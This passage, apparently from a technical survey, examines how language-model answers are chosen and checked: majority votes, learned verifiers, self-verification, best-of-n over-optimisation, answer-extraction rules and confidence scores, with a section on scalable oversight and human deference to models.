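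Luck can't explain these results. With three legal moves per step, random choices would produce a given 200-step plan about once in $10^{95}$ attempts. Several of the models' valid plans were longer than that, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found for an elevator problem. Some later descriptions overstate the results. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) credits the models with valid plans for up to 477 blocks and up to 1,194 steps. But in the table by Corrêa and colleagues, 477 blocks is the upper limit of the test set, and 1,194 steps is the longest plan that LAMA, another classical planner, found for that set.

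Kambhampati also thinks that models retrieve approximate solutions from their training data, an objection that doesn't depend on a helpful person. He proposed testing this by changing the names in the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 5.7% fewer problems with the names changed. Its reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so earlier exposure may have helped there. But it never identified the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names.

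Kambhampati could reply that further training on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval, as he wrote about fine-tuning in 2024. This is where the two sides disagree. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a well-known method: it put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement. Applying this method to a new problem without a mistake takes more than looking up a stored plan, but the model didn't have to invent the method.

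Self-critique may have improved too. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains from a method that uses no outside checker. The model judges its own plans, then tries again with its earlier attempts and their criticisms as context.

### When the person doesn't know the answer

Outside puzzles, people often ask a model because they don't know the answer. Researchers on scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The people seemed to be catching the model's mistakes.

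*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, reanalyses the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they didn't. Suppose a person knows half the answers on a four-option test and would score 62.5% by guessing the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time on both halves. Answering the known half and deferring to the model on the other half gives 85%, even though the person finds no flaws in the model's arguments and accepts every mistake it makes on the unknown half.

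The evidence for this is indirect. Participants who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. If the gains came from cross-examining the model, one might expect the opposite. But hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear on the other test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Few participants could have known those answers, so the strategy doesn't explain the gains there.

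Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the main one, 106 people answered two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got research guidance from GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The final answers were right 73% of the time in the group with guidance and 74% in the group without it, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. After their research, participants had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right.

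The Clever Hans charge doesn't explain GPT-4's accuracy here, because the model had written its answers beforehand and the participants couldn't have steered it to the right ones. The best reply from those who credit the model is to compare it with Hans. When Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answers, Hans's accuracy collapsed. GPT-4 still scored 75% on these questions, where guessing would give 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 planning problems with nobody replying to it.

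The charge still applies in part when a person doesn't know the answer but can recognise a mistake. That person does the same checking as VAL and deserves credit for rejecting the bad plans, but the model still had to produce the good one. People sometimes miss mistakes. When Valmeekam's group gave GPT-4's suggestions to 48 people solving Blocksworld problems, three accepted a wrong suggestion, and the 48 participants overall did no better than people without suggestions. Someone who can't check the answer at all may keep the most plausible candidate. If it is right, that person deserves little of the credit, but also had no good way of knowing it was right.

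## Majority votes and learned scorers on mathematics problems

VAL can check a Blocksworld plan without being given a solution, because it only has to apply the rules of the puzzle. Mathematical word problems don't come with rules like that. If a problem asks how many sodas are left after a party, a program can't easily check whether 11 is correct unless someone gives it the answer. To choose among candidates, developers therefore train a second model to rate them, or count which final answer comes up most often.

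### Rating and counting

At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained learned scorers, which they called verifiers. They first collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve, and kept about 1,000 of them for testing. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a GPT-3 model on the training problems and their written solutions.
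2. Have this model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
3. Train a second model, the scorer, to predict these labels from the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions, score each one and return the solution with the highest score.

The answer key is needed in step 2 but not in step 4. The scorer isn't given the answer to a new problem, though it has been trained on many answers to similar problems. The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through flawed reasoning is also labeled correct.

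With the full training set, the scorer helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues stopped step 1 after two passes through the training problems because the solutions became too similar with more training. The model's single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right fell.

A few months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, described a method that needs neither a second model nor an answer key:

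1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its steps.
2. Sample several solutions to the new problem (40 in their main experiments).
3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each solution.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The sum counts how many of the $m$ solutions end in the answer $a$. The method is called a majority vote, but the winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

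Wang and colleagues reasoned that several correct routes often lead to the right answer, while wrong solutions are less likely to reach the same answer as each other. On GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a majority vote. Giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability per token didn't help, with an accuracy of 74.1%. The model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, including the wrong ones.

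A vote can't help much if the model's answers contain no information about the problem. In one test, models had to say whether a coin still showed heads after four people may have flipped it. UL2, a smaller model, was right 50.4% of the time with a single answer and 50.5% with a vote. PaLM improved from 88.2% to 91.2%.

With enough samples, the result of a vote depends almost entirely on the model, the prompt and the sampler's settings, so it is fairly good evidence of what the model tends to answer. By contrast, an answer that a scorer picked from 100 candidates may be one the model hardly ever gives.

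### When a wrong answer is the most popular

Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%. The remaining 30% are scattered over many other answers. Ten samples contain at least one right answer with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

A perfect filter would almost always succeed, but a vote usually fails. If a coin toss decides ties, the chances are:

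| Samples | At least one is right | The vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

A vote over ten samples is right slightly more often than a single sample because the scattered answers rarely win. Beyond that, adding samples only makes the popular wrong answer more likely to win. If the right answer had the 40% share and the popular wrong answer had the 30% share, a vote over 1,000 samples would almost always be right, even though most of the individual samples would be wrong. A small difference in how often the model gives each answer can therefore determine whether voting makes it look reliable or hopeless on that problem.

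Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) give a more extreme real case in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. Problem 11 of the second 2024 AIME exam, an American contest for high-school students, is to find the number of triples of non-negative integers that satisfy two equations. In 200 samples, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 1, which is wrong, 124 times and 601, the right answer, only once, so drawing more samples would not realistically have made 601 win the vote.

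The single correct sample isn't strong evidence that Gemini could solve the problem, either. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 200 blind guesses would include any given answer about 18% of the time. Someone would have to read the solution to find out whether the reasoning leads to 601. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini check the reasoning in each candidate solution 50 times. The solution that ended in 601 got an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the solutions that ended in 1. The highest score for any wrong answer was 0.76.

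### Ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how far sampling alone can go. They took 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for each of 128 problems from MATH, which is generally harder than GSM8K.

With 100 samples per problem, at least one was right on 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000, this rose to 98.44%, or all but two. Three methods of selecting an answer were tested: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a learned scorer trained on preferences), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result from these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra 9,900 samples produced a right answer for about 20 more problems, but selection got only about one more problem right.

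All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. This is expected for a vote, since right answers that turn up only after thousands of samples are too rare to win. When right answers are rare, a scorer that seldom approves a typical wrong candidate can still usually select a wrong answer. For example, if one candidate in 200 is right and a scorer approves it along with 5% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong candidates pass too, and a random pick from those approved is right about one time in eleven.

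A larger pool of candidates can make a scorer's choices worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter scorer improved up to 400 candidates and then declined. They suspected that a longer search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly.

Extra samples were much more useful when tests could check the candidates. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. However, about 11% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code.

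The share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts is hard to interpret as a measure of ability, especially for weak models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on the first attempt, but 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. If the answer to a problem is a whole number below 1,000, a program that guesses such numbers at random will almost certainly hit it in 10,000 tries. Some of Pythia's correct answers may be no better than random guesses.

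The evidence is better for the larger Llama model. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its GSM8K solutions that had correct final answers, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. Even on problems that the model solved in at most 10% of samples, 11 of the 15 solutions they read had valid reasoning. Three of the other four were for a problem with a mistake in the answer key. So on GSM8K, which is easier than MATH, the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. They didn't grade solutions to MATH problems, so the same may not be true there.

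The faulty problem also shows how this kind of measurement can go wrong. In 10,000 attempts, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version never gave the wrong answer that was listed as correct, so it was marked as failing, while the smaller model got credit for giving that answer.

### Narrowing the gap

More recent work tries to narrow the generation-verification gap with better scorers. Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues built by combining scoring models, closed most of the gap that a majority vote leaves. It needs to weight the scorers well, because averaging them doesn't work. Selecting answers by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1% accuracy over the four test sets, compared with 68.4% for always taking the first candidate. On mathematics problems, averaging gave 75.4%, worse than the first candidate's 78.0%.

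To set the weights, Weaver estimates how accurate each scorer is, almost without an answer key. It turns each score into a yes or a no and looks at how often two scorers agree. Suppose that half of the candidates are right, and that two scorers each approve half of all candidates. If both decide by tossing coins, they approve the same candidate 25% of the time. If both approve 90% of the right candidates and 10% of the wrong ones, they do so 41% of the time:

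$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.41.$$

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of right candidates, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that scorer $i$ approves a right and a wrong candidate. Then scorers $i$ and $j$ both approve with probability

$$\pi\, a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\, b_i b_j.$$

Each pair of scorers gives an equation like this, and Weaver searches for the values that best fit all the observed rates. It estimates $\pi$ from the few questions that have correct labels.

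The calculation assumes that the scorers make mistakes independently. If two of them both give long solutions higher scores, they will agree on long wrong ones, and Weaver will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding scorers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples. They also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, grouped by the ratio of correct to incorrect candidates. Without an answer key, a user would have to estimate that ratio.

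Weaver can also perform poorly when correct candidates are very rare, as on one set of olympiad-style problems. It used a lot of compute because it ran 33 scorers, some as large as the model that wrote the answers. A small model trained to imitate the combined score kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

Zhao and colleagues used no outside scorers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the candidates and also judged them:

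1. Sample 200 solutions.
2. For each solution, ask the model to rewrite it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, look for errors, and decide whether the final answer is correct. Do this 50 times and average the verdicts.
3. If one solution is clearly ahead, return it.
4. If the three best solutions are within 5% of each other and disagree on the answer, have the model compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most comparisons.

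| Test set | Questions | One sample | Vote over 200 | Self-verification of 200 | At least one of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, exam II | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

On the AIME, self-verification chose the right answer on four of the seven questions that the vote had missed despite having a right answer in the pool. A vote over 1,000 samples solved three questions, one fewer than a vote over 200. These are single runs on few questions, so differences of one or two questions may be due to chance. The last column also overstates the model's ability in places, because some of the LiveBench puzzles ask for three yes-or-no answers. These have only eight possible combinations, so 200 attempts can include the right one by chance.

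Step 4 was important because without it, self-verification solved only 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than a simple vote. Language models often overlook mistakes when they read one solution at a time, but two solutions that disagree show where a mistake might be. GPT-4 had the same weakness when it approved most of its own invalid Blocksworld plans. Zhao and colleagues also collected hard cases from their experiments and gave other models one solution at a time. GPT-4o identified 31% of the wrong solutions, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview identified 69%. Newer models may do much better.

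Zhao and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 candidates. They looked only at questions for which the pool contained a right answer, and found that self-verification became more accurate as the pool grew. They think a larger pool is more likely to include a right solution that is also well written, and therefore easier to verify. Both findings can be true, since a larger pool contains better right solutions as well as more convincing wrong ones. A judge that examines each solution carefully may be helped by the better solutions more than it is misled by the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also left out the questions that a vote already answered correctly, so their trend describes the harder part of the test.

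They estimated that this checking would take about 130 million tokens for one AIME question, or $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding poor candidates early and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge cut the estimate to $12. With Flash as the judge, the method solved seven AIME questions instead of eight. On MATH it solved 456 problems, again fewer than a majority vote did.

These results also matter for interpreting the scores of commercial modes that run several attempts in parallel and show the user one answer. With the same number of attempts, the same model solved four AIME questions under one selection rule and eight under another, so knowing that a mode makes 200 attempts would not be enough to interpret its score. To judge how much of the result came from the model's first attempt, a reader would need the number of attempts, the selection rule and the single-attempt score.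 It would also help to know whether the developers trained the scorer on similar problems with known answers.

### Scoring the reasoning backwards

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tries a different kind of scorer. Normally a model reads a problem $P$, writes a reasoning trace $C$ and then gives an answer $A$. Korman trained a second model to go backwards, from the problem and the answer to the trace. To score a candidate, this inverse model reads the problem and the candidate's own answer, and computes how probable the trace is on average per token:

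$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|+1} \log q(C \mid P, A).$$

Here $|C|$ is the length of the trace, and the added 1 is for the token that ends it. The harness returns the candidate with the highest score.

Korman trained the inverse model on traces that had led to right answers. This alone didn't work well because the answer given to the model tended to have no effect on its output. Korman therefore also trained it to assign higher probabilities to traces with right answers than to traces with wrong ones. Like the scorer of Cobbe and colleagues, the model needed an answer key only during training.

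The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 75, 7, 7 and 4 to make 244: 4 × (75 − 7 − 7). The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote 32 candidates per problem. A majority vote picked a wrong candidate in 24.7% of cases, compared with 3.1% for the inverse model.

These percentages cover only the 3,483 problems for which the 32 candidates included at least one right and at least one wrong answer. On the other problems, every filter gets the same result. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to compare filters, but 96.9% is therefore not the accuracy of the whole system. If the problems came from the 5,000 in the test set, and the model never solved about 10% of those in 32 attempts, then overall accuracy was roughly 73% with a vote and 88% with the filter that scored 96.9%. No filter could have exceeded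 about 90%.

Choosing the candidate with the shortest trace, a much simpler rule, already closed half the gap and was wrong in 13.1% of cases. It works because the model tends to write more when it tries one idea after another without success. The inverse model clearly did better. It also needed fewer samples, reaching 96.2% with about four per problem when it returned the first candidate whose score passed a threshold.

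But Countdown doesn't need a learned scorer. A short program can evaluate each expression, check that it uses the right numbers, and find a correct candidate whenever there is one. This makes the puzzle a useful test, because results are easy to check. The method would be valuable if it also worked where no such program exists, but so far there is little evidence that it does. On GSM8K, the inverse model picked a right answer for 76.5% of 472 mixed problems, and a majority vote did so for 75.4%. Korman describes this difference of about five problems as within noise. Korman suspects that the inverse model does better on Countdown partly because the answer there is a whole expression, which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number.

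The two methods also fail on different problems:

| Problems with right and wrong candidates | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right candidates in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, all others | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, right candidates in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, all others | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

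A vote can pick the right answer even when most candidates are wrong, because an answer with 40% of the votes can win if the wrong answers are scattered. The Countdown figures contradict Korman's claim that a vote is by construction no better than choosing at random in such cases. On GSM8K, the inverse model did better than the vote when the most common answer was likely to be wrong, but on some other problems it replaced the vote's correct answer with a wrong one. Without the answer key, a user can't tell which kind of problem they have.

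### Finding the answer in the text

Before a program can count or grade answers, it has to find them in the text. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". If a solution ended with "The answer is 3 dozen, or 36", this rule would record 3 instead of 36.

With current reasoning models, the choice of answer-extraction rule can matter more than the choice of model. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with several extraction rules, and counted an output as wrong if the rule found no answer in it.

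| How the program finds the answer | Score of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|
| Looks for an exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 3.3% |
| Uses a looser rule from the same evaluation software | 33.3% |
| Recognises many more phrasings and symbols | 89.6% |
| The prompt also asks for a particular format | 93.5% |
| The model reads its own output and states the answer again | 95.0% |

The 3.3% is obviously too low to reflect the model's ability in school mathematics, but less extreme errors are easy to miss. A small model based on DeepSeek's R1 scored 85.1% with the looser rule and seemed far better than Qwen3-32B, but with the broader rule it scored 83.4% and was behind. Different rules also changed the order of three Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, the test of factual knowledge.

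For the last row, Jo and colleagues give the model the question and its earlier output, followed by "Answer:", and the model writes a new, short answer. They acknowledge that this can differ from the answer it had already stated, so the method may sometimes correct a mistake rather than find an answer. When they checked GSM8K cases in which this method and a rule disagreed, the new answer was correct 16.3% of the time and the rule's answer 6.1%, so neither was correct in most of these cases.

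In a vote, extraction also determines which answers count as the same. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions reach the right answer, written as 1/2 in 22 of them and as 0.5 in 18. If 30 other solutions share a wrong answer, a program that compares answers character by character will select the wrong one, by 30 votes to 22. Such a program would also count the Countdown answers 4 × (75 − 7 − 7) and (75 − (7 + 7)) × 4 separately, although both are correct.

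Counting stops working when the answers are long, since two essays or proofs are almost never identical, but it may still be possible to check parts of them. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about medical images, where several candidates may make or deny the same claim about an image. Checking one claim can then count for some candidates and against others. In the paper's idealised example, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Six checks of single claims are enough to identify the right candidate, while checking only whole candidates takes 60 checks to find it with a probability above 95%.

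## Whether automatic scorers select for sound reasoning

A scorer can beat a majority vote without assessing the reasoning. On the Countdown puzzles, keeping the candidate with the shortest trace closed half the gap between a vote and a perfect filter. Researchers can test whether a scorer depends on the reasoning by damaging the links between the steps in every candidate, keeping the sentences fluent, and checking whether the scorer still picks as many right answers.

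### Scoring damaged reasoning

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, ran this experiment on confidence measures, which rate a candidate by the probabilities that a language model assigns to its text. They tested three, each averaged over all the tokens in the candidate:

- Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the text.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means high confidence.
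- Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

Such filters use few resources because they need neither an answer key nor a separately trained scorer. The filter that ranked Codex's programs by average log-probability is one example.

Three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) each wrote ten candidates per question. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two tests of logical reasoning, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. Kim and Kim kept the most confident candidate, then recomputed the confidence scores after altering how the model read the traces. They made five alterations:

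1. Hide the earlier steps, so that the model scores each sentence without seeing the ones before it. A harsher version hides the question as well.
2. Compute the scores with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model that struggles to follow long arguments.
3. Shuffle the sentences.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each sentence separately.
5. Cut off the end of the trace.

For log-likelihood, the normal score of a trace with $n$ tokens is

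$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \log p\left(s^k_l \mid x,\, T_{<k},\, s^k_{<l}\right),$$

where $s^k_l$ is token $l$ of step $k$, $x$ is the question and $T_{<k}$ stands for the earlier steps. Hiding the earlier steps removes $T_{<k}$. A sentence that contradicts the previous one then gets no penalty for it.

Accuracy fell only a little. Averaging the appendix results over all measures, models and tests gives 57.6% for the original traces, 56.4% for shuffled ones and 56.0% with the small model. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and accuracy stayed roughly stable when most of the trace was missing. Kim and Kim conclude that the measures mainly reflect fluency and familiar wording.

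Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B scores about 36% on GSM8K in the main tables but over 96% in the appendix. When the steps are hidden, the main table shows an average loss of 1.5 points, or 2.1 if the question is hidden too, while the text reports a loss of 6.9 points for Phi alone. The finding that the losses are small is more reliable than any particular number.

The importance of a one- or two-point loss also depends on how much the filter had gained over a random pick. If a random pick from the ten candidates were right 55% of the time, choosing by confidence would have added 2.6 points, and shuffling would have removed nearly half of that gain. Kim and Kim mention a random baseline for only one model on one test, as an example. The paraphrasing and truncation tests used only Qwen on MATH-500, where the model was right about 96% of the time, so the choice of candidate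 could make little difference.

The experiment also damaged all ten candidates in the same way, so it didn't test whether a confidence measure would score a sound trace above a broken one, or detect a false equation. It does suggest that these measures get most of their information from individual sentences, and little from how one sentence follows from another.

As a remedy, Kim and Kim subtract the part of the score that survives when the earlier steps and the question are hidden:

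$$R_{\text{new}} = R - 0.5\,\hat{R}.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary score and $\hat{R}$ is the score with the context hidden. Subtracting $\hat{R}$ should remove some of the credit for fluency. According to the paper's text, the new score raises average accuracy from 38.72% to 39.11%. But in the paper's test-by-test comparison, it does worse than self-certainty on all five tests, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. Shuffling lowers it by 1.0 points and self-certainty by 1.3, so it isn't more sensitive to damaged reasoning either.

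### How more candidates expose a scorer's errors

Flaws in a scorer matter more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but contains something that the scorer rates above everything else. A set of 10 candidates will include one like this about 1% of the time, a set of 100 about 10% of the time, and a set of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring answer from 5,000 candidates will therefore nearly always return a worthless one. Researchers use the term "over-optimisation" for searching so far that a higher score no longer means a better answer.

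Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as an answer's true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then used best-of-n to select the answers that a smaller model scored highest, and used the gold score to check whether those answers were better.

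To compare different amounts of selection, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers away from what the model normally writes. For best-of-n they calculated it as

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. At $n = 100$ this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

The formula follows from ranking the model's possible answers by score. Let $u$ be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For a random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while for the best of $n$ its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers:

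$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$. In bits, the shift for 100 candidates is 5.2, somewhat less than the 6.6 bits of selection. The best of 100 candidates isn't always in the top 1% of what the model can write, so the selected answers are more varied than that.

This calculation assumes that candidates never repeat or tie. In general, the formula is an upper bound (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025), and the true shift can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a model that produces one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the shift never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ is.

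In the experiments, the gold score first rose with more selection and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, this curve fitted the results for best-of-n well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$R$ is the improvement over a single sample, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times as many nats. If a scorer's curve peaked at 100 candidates, the improvement would fall to zero at about five million. Using too many candidates therefore wastes computing power long before it makes the answers worse than a single sample. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

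Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, where quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in quality. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates would score about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above average, but would be only about 1.8 better. More candidates would still improve the selected answer. For quality to fall, the scorer's errors must be especially large or systematic among the candidates it rates highest.

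Scorers improve slowly with more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded each scorer's gain at the best number of candidates. This peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, $M$ grew 500-fold but $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by only 40%. For the smallest scorer, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the relationship is uncertain.

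Both studies used a reward model to define which answers were good, so the results may not carry over exactly to human judgement or to mathematics. But the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 candidates fits the same pattern, and they used an answer key to define which solutions were right.

### A verifier that solves the question itself

A language model used as a judge can also pick the right candidate by solving the problem itself and choosing the candidate that matches its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study from Meta, separates the ability to select an answer from the ability to solve the problem, using multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B received frames from each video and wrote eight answers with reasoning. A second model, the verifier, received its own set of frames and picked one of the eight.

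The study adds two controls. Strict scoring gives the verifier no credit for naming an option that none of the candidates chose, even if that option is right, because it can't have selected it from them. The Selection Increment compares the same verifier with and without the candidates:

$$\text{SI} = \text{accuracy with the candidates} - \text{accuracy without them}.$$

Strict scoring alone isn't enough to show that a verifier selects for sound reasoning, because a verifier that has solved the question itself will often find its answer among the eight candidates and get credit for selecting it.

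| Test | Verifier | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier with eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| MLVU-Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% |

On TempCompass, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.94 points when it was given the eight candidates, but its Selection Increment was −1.08, meaning it did slightly better when it answered alone. The margin over the vote is therefore not evidence that Muse is good at judging another model's answers. Strict scoring lowers its accuracy with the candidates from 87.2% to 83.3%, which removes about half of that margin. A user would get the best result here by asking Muse directly, without paying for the candidates.

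A large Selection Increment doesn't show good judgement either. Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest verifier, gained 19.3 points on Video-Holmes from seeing the eight candidates, because they were better than its own answers. But it chose correctly only 51.8% of the time, while a random pick would have been right 55.6% of the time.

The best evidence of useful selection comes from Video-Holmes, where GPT-5.6 Sol's selections beat both the vote and the model's own unaided answers. But strict scoring cuts its lead over the vote from 3.1 points to 1.8, and the study doesn't report that smaller lead as established. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both of these stronger verifiers made the results worse.

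Phi also tended to pick options near the top of the list. On EgoSchema, a test with five options per question, option A was correct 20.2% of the time. Phi chose it 4.4 percentage points more often than that with 16 video frames and 8.0 points more often with 48, while every capable verifier stayed within 1.4 points. The excess appeared only when Phi replied with a bare letter instead of the requested answer format. The study describes this as a failure of verifiers below a certain ability, but only one weak model showed a clear bias towards early options. Option A was always listed first, so Phi may have favoured the letter rather than the position.

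Researchers could use the same controls in mathematics or programming, but the results may be very different. Video questions have only a few possible answers, and the verifiers chose between final letters rather than arguments. In mathematics, checking a written solution can be much easier than finding one. In the AIME test by Zhao and colleagues, for example, Gemini rarely solved a question with a single sample, so most of its success in picking among its own solutions can't come from solving the questions directly.

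### Land's judges for visual puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system whose judges read the candidates' explanations in full:

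1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 write up to 29 candidates. Some get the puzzle as text and some as an image, and others write a program that transforms the grid. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system stops there.
2. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each one reads the puzzle and all the candidates in a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, and names the two most likely grids.
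3. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

The test's organisers measured a score of 72.9% on private puzzles. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard at the time, scored 54.2%. Land calls these scores a snapshot, and newer models had already narrowed the gap by the time he wrote.

To see what the judges contributed, Land analysed 167 test grids from the public puzzles. At least one candidate was right for 144 of them. Submitting the two most common candidates for each grid would have solved 120, and the judges' selections solved 127. The judges therefore solved seven of the 24 grids that had a correct candidate but that a vote would have missed.

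In one of the seven cases, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one candidate was right. The judges said that most candidates had found the same rule, which stamps a pattern onto the grid, and differed only in what to do at the edge. The judges therefore used one guess for each way of handling the edge. Counting votes can't choose guesses on that basis, although having a second guess clearly helped.

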